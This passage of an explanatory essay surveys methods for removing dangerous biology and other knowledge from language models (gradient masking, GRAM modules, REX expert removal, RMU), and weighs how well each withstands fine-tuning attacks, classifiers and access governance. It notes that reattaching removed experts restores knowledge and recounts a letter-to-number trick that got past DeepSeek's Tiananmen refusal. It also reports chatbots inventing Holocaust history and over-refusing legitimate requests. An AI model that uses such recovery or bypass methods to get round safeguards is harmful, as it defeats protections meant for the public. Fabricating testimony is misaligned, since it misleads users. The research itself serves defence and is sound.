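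The removal was about as durable as filtering. When the researchers retrained each model on data that was half biology, the masked model and the strictly filtered one both needed 350 steps to match an ordinary model. The weakly filtered one needed 325, and a model treated with the unlearning method RMU needed only 50.

Ideally, the model would know plenty of biology before the developer removes the reserved part, so that vetted users could have the full version. With the settings above, it knew only as much biology as an ordinary model does after 15% of the training. Looser settings raised this to 70%, and removal then reduced it to 12%, which is somewhat worse than filtering. A developer therefore has to balance how useful the full version is against how thoroughly the knowledge is removed from the public one.

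The models were too small to do well enough on tests of dangerous knowledge, so the researchers measured how well the models predicted text. Biology made up nearly 4% of the training text, probably a far larger share than weapons material would.

### One model with several switches

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes the direct successor, GRAM, which gives each sensitive subject its own removable module. The researchers trained a model with 800 million parameters and four extra modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Text about virology always adjusts the virology module, but in this experiment it adjusted the shared part of the model only about half the time. A developer can turn each module on or off, so one training run yields 16 versions. Training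 a separate filtered model for each of the five versions the researchers compared would have taken five times as much compute.

When the labels were accurate, turning off a module had about the same effect as never training the model on that module's subject. Fine-tuning on roughly half a million tokens restored little of the missing knowledge, but the same attack mostly reversed an unlearning method applied after training. Roland and colleagues describe the attack as limited and expect a larger one to recover more.

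GRAM's advantage over filtering appeared when the researchers removed half of the labels. With its modules off, the GRAM model predicted text on the restricted subjects as well as an ordinary model would after 60% of its training. The filtered model did as well as an ordinary model would after 85%. Even at 60%, a model can still predict much of this text, but much of what helps it predict a virology paper is ordinary scientific English, so the measure can't show how much dangerous detail remained.

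The researchers repeated the comparison with accurate labels at seven model sizes, up to 5 billion parameters. As models grew, those without the restricted text fell further behind an ordinary model on the restricted subjects, and GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size. The researchers trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. They also tested a simpler design, which adds small sets of parameters to a finished model that never saw the restricted text. It did about as well with accurate labels but worse when several sets were active together.

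Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the research preliminary and says the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and may never do so. Nobody yet knows whether post-training would blur the separation between the modules. Some dangerous abilities may be so intertwined with general knowledge that no method can separate them.

### Adding a removable part to a finished model

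Both methods require training a model from scratch, so they don't help with models that already exist. Attempts to find the parameters that hold a piece of knowledge in a finished model have gone badly so far. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026) tested four ways of locating knowledge or skills. Some did no better than untargeted changes, and the results for the others were inconclusive. The researchers also tried to make a model with 8 billion parameters forget the programming language Perl. Changing a single layer worked cleanly, but eight training examples restored at least half of the lost skill. In one run that changed all 36 layers, the share of working programs fell from 46% to 11% within six steps, which left almost no chance to stop at the right moment.

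Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, instead move the knowledge into new parameters and then remove those parameters. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks called experts and a router that sends each token to a few of them. They find the eight experts in each layer used most for dangerous text relative to ordinary text, copy them, and weaken the originals. They then continue training, updating only the copies and the router on dangerous text and training on ordinary text without the copies. Finally, they remove the copies and use RMU to clean up the dangerous knowledge that remains.

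The table gives accuracy on the WMDP-Bio test, where guessing scores 25%. The three models have 26 to 35 billion parameters or have a similar design.

| Version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts removed | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| New experts removed, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Then fine-tuned with the experts attached, and the experts removed again | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
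| Or fine-tuned without the experts | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |

Removing the experts accounts for less than half of the initial drop, and RMU accounts for the rest. But reattaching the experts to the cleaned Qwen model raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%, so they did hold most of the knowledge. Qwen's general ability fell somewhat, from 82.4% to 77.2% on MMLU, with most of the loss in biology and health.

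Jin and colleagues emphasise the fourth row, where their method clearly beats every unlearning method they tested. In that row, a developer does all the fine-tuning with the experts in place and removes them just before release. Members of the public wouldn't have the experts, so the last row is a better guide to what would happen after release. In the last row, the scores rose to between 56% and 65%, even though the researchers fine-tuned on ordinary instructions with the life sciences removed. That is still better than RMU alone, which ended between 72% and 81% after the same fine-tuning. An attacker who fine-tuned on relevant papers would presumably recover more.

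*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the idea to unwanted behaviour that a model picks up during later training. In experiments on models of up to 32 billion parameters, extra parameters absorb this behaviour. These extra parameters resemble Riché and colleagues' inoculation adapters, except that they learn the behaviour during the main training instead of beforehand.

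### A database for trusted users

O'Brien and colleagues propose a separate database that a filtered model would consult only for trusted users. This is the closest parallel to an archive. Each document keeps its author and date, and the operator can correct it, withdraw it or log who consulted it. The operator could also follow Orentlicher's rule by linking a disputed document to the challenge, so that the model always receives both, which nobody can guarantee with knowledge stored in parameters.

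However, a model that looks up a paper may understand it less well than one that learned the subject during training. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that even fine-tuning on a subject may work less well than including it in pretraining. This is a reason to prefer removable parameters for expert work. The database also conflicts with circuit breaking, which stops a filtered model from using dangerous information in the prompt. A developer would have to omit that safeguard from the version for trusted users. Those users can also read and copy what the model retrieves.

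### Something has to have seen the content

Each of these arrangements requires a tool that can identify harmful material, and somebody has to build that tool from examples. O'Brien and colleagues used a collection of 24,453 documents on biological threats to make their filter's word list and train its classifier. The collection's owners share it only with researchers who apply for access. Such texts can be filtered out of a model's training data because a person, another model and an archive have retained them.

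A developer can use the same division of labour after release. A separate classifier checks users' requests and the model's answers and blocks those that look dangerous, so the main model doesn't need to have learned the harmful content itself. The classifier outputs only a score, so it can't give anyone harmful instructions. The developer can also retrain it when a new kind of attack appears, which takes far less compute than retraining the main model.

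The classifier for the pathogen text could stay on the developer's servers, much as the police keep images of abuse. But anyone who downloads the main model can run it without the classifier, and users of the hosted model can rephrase a request until it gets through. O'Brien and colleagues expect classifiers to reduce successful attacks but not stop them all, and Anthropic acknowledges that robust classifiers tend to block harmless requests too.

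### Who holds the key

Public rules govern access to the Stasi files, and people can go to court over them. A company with a removable virology module could refuse a university laboratory access without giving a reason, or sell it to a richer customer with worse intentions. Roland and colleagues write of trusted users with a legitimate need but leave to future work which institutions would decide who qualifies. A fair system would need published criteria and a way to appeal, and the developer would have to disclose which subjects it had restricted.

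A government could also misuse gradient masking, which works whether or not the subject is dangerous. It could order developers to put the history of a massacre in the removable part of a model. The public version might then contain nothing about the massacre, while officials kept the full version. That would reverse the purpose of Orentlicher's principles, which protect records of abuse from the state that committed it.

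The removable part is also a target for theft. A thief who obtained the removable experts from Jin and colleagues' Qwen model could restore nearly all its dangerous knowledge at once, without further training. A filtered model has no such part, although its developer may still hold the original documents.

Developers who release a model's parameters have to test the exact version they publish. They often round the parameters after training to save space, and rounding can weaken unlearning. In one of Proud and Fram's early runs, two unlearning methods made correct Perl code less probable, but the effect was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the rounded copy. Rounding can also hide an attacker's progress. It erased about 82% of what the gentlest attack had recovered, but almost none of what attacks with larger adjustments had recovered, so it offers no real protection.

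Scattered labelling errors do less damage with removable parameters than with filtering. The experiments mostly hid labels at random, but a real classifier is more likely to miss a whole category, such as papers in another language or instructions inside a novel. The removable parameters might then never learn to absorb that category. The Wikipedia experiment is somewhat reassuring because it used a real classifier, but biology articles are much easier to spot than disguised instructions.

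A model without the knowledge may also be unable to judge a request in context. The models trained without medical text could recognise a medical question but struggled to tell one branch of medicine from another. A similar model might recognise that a question concerns viruses but miss the one dangerous step in a long list. It could then refuse a vaccine researcher or help an attacker. A classifier trained on the subject could make the decision instead, but it would need the whole conversation and possibly some information about the user.

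### How chatbots answer questions about atrocities

Search engines have long controlled most people's access to the history of atrocities. Makhortykh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which search engines drew on a narrow set of sources, repeated official accounts, or focused mostly on a single site of killing. A chatbot can be selective in the same ways without showing it. Makhortykh and colleagues also see benefits in generative AI, such as generated voices or faces that let survivors tell their stories without revealing who they are.

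In a 2024 report on AI and the Holocaust, UNESCO warned that ChatGPT had made up a campaign of mass drownings of Jews and that Google's Bard had produced false quotations from witnesses. These two examples from old models don't show how often current chatbots invent history. But fabricated testimony is especially harmful, because deniers can use one exposed fake to cast doubt on real testimony.

In *Stochastic lies* (2024), Makhortykh and other researchers systematically tested three chatbots on common Russian disinformation about the war in Ukraine, including the false claim that Ukraine had committed genocide in the Donbas. More than a quarter of the answers differed from what experts considered accurate, and asking the same question again could produce a different answer. A historian who checks a chatbot once may therefore get a correct answer while the next user gets a wrong one.

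Refusals can also distort the record. Makhortykh and colleagues note that the image generator Midjourney banned a list of words to prevent graphic pictures. Such a list can block images that memorialize an atrocity as easily as images that glorify it. In January 2025, journalists found that DeepSeek's chatbot would not discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. But when the Guardian asked it to replace some letters with numbers, it described the man who had stood in front of the tanks. The information was still in the model, but users could reach it only through a trick and had nobody to appeal to.
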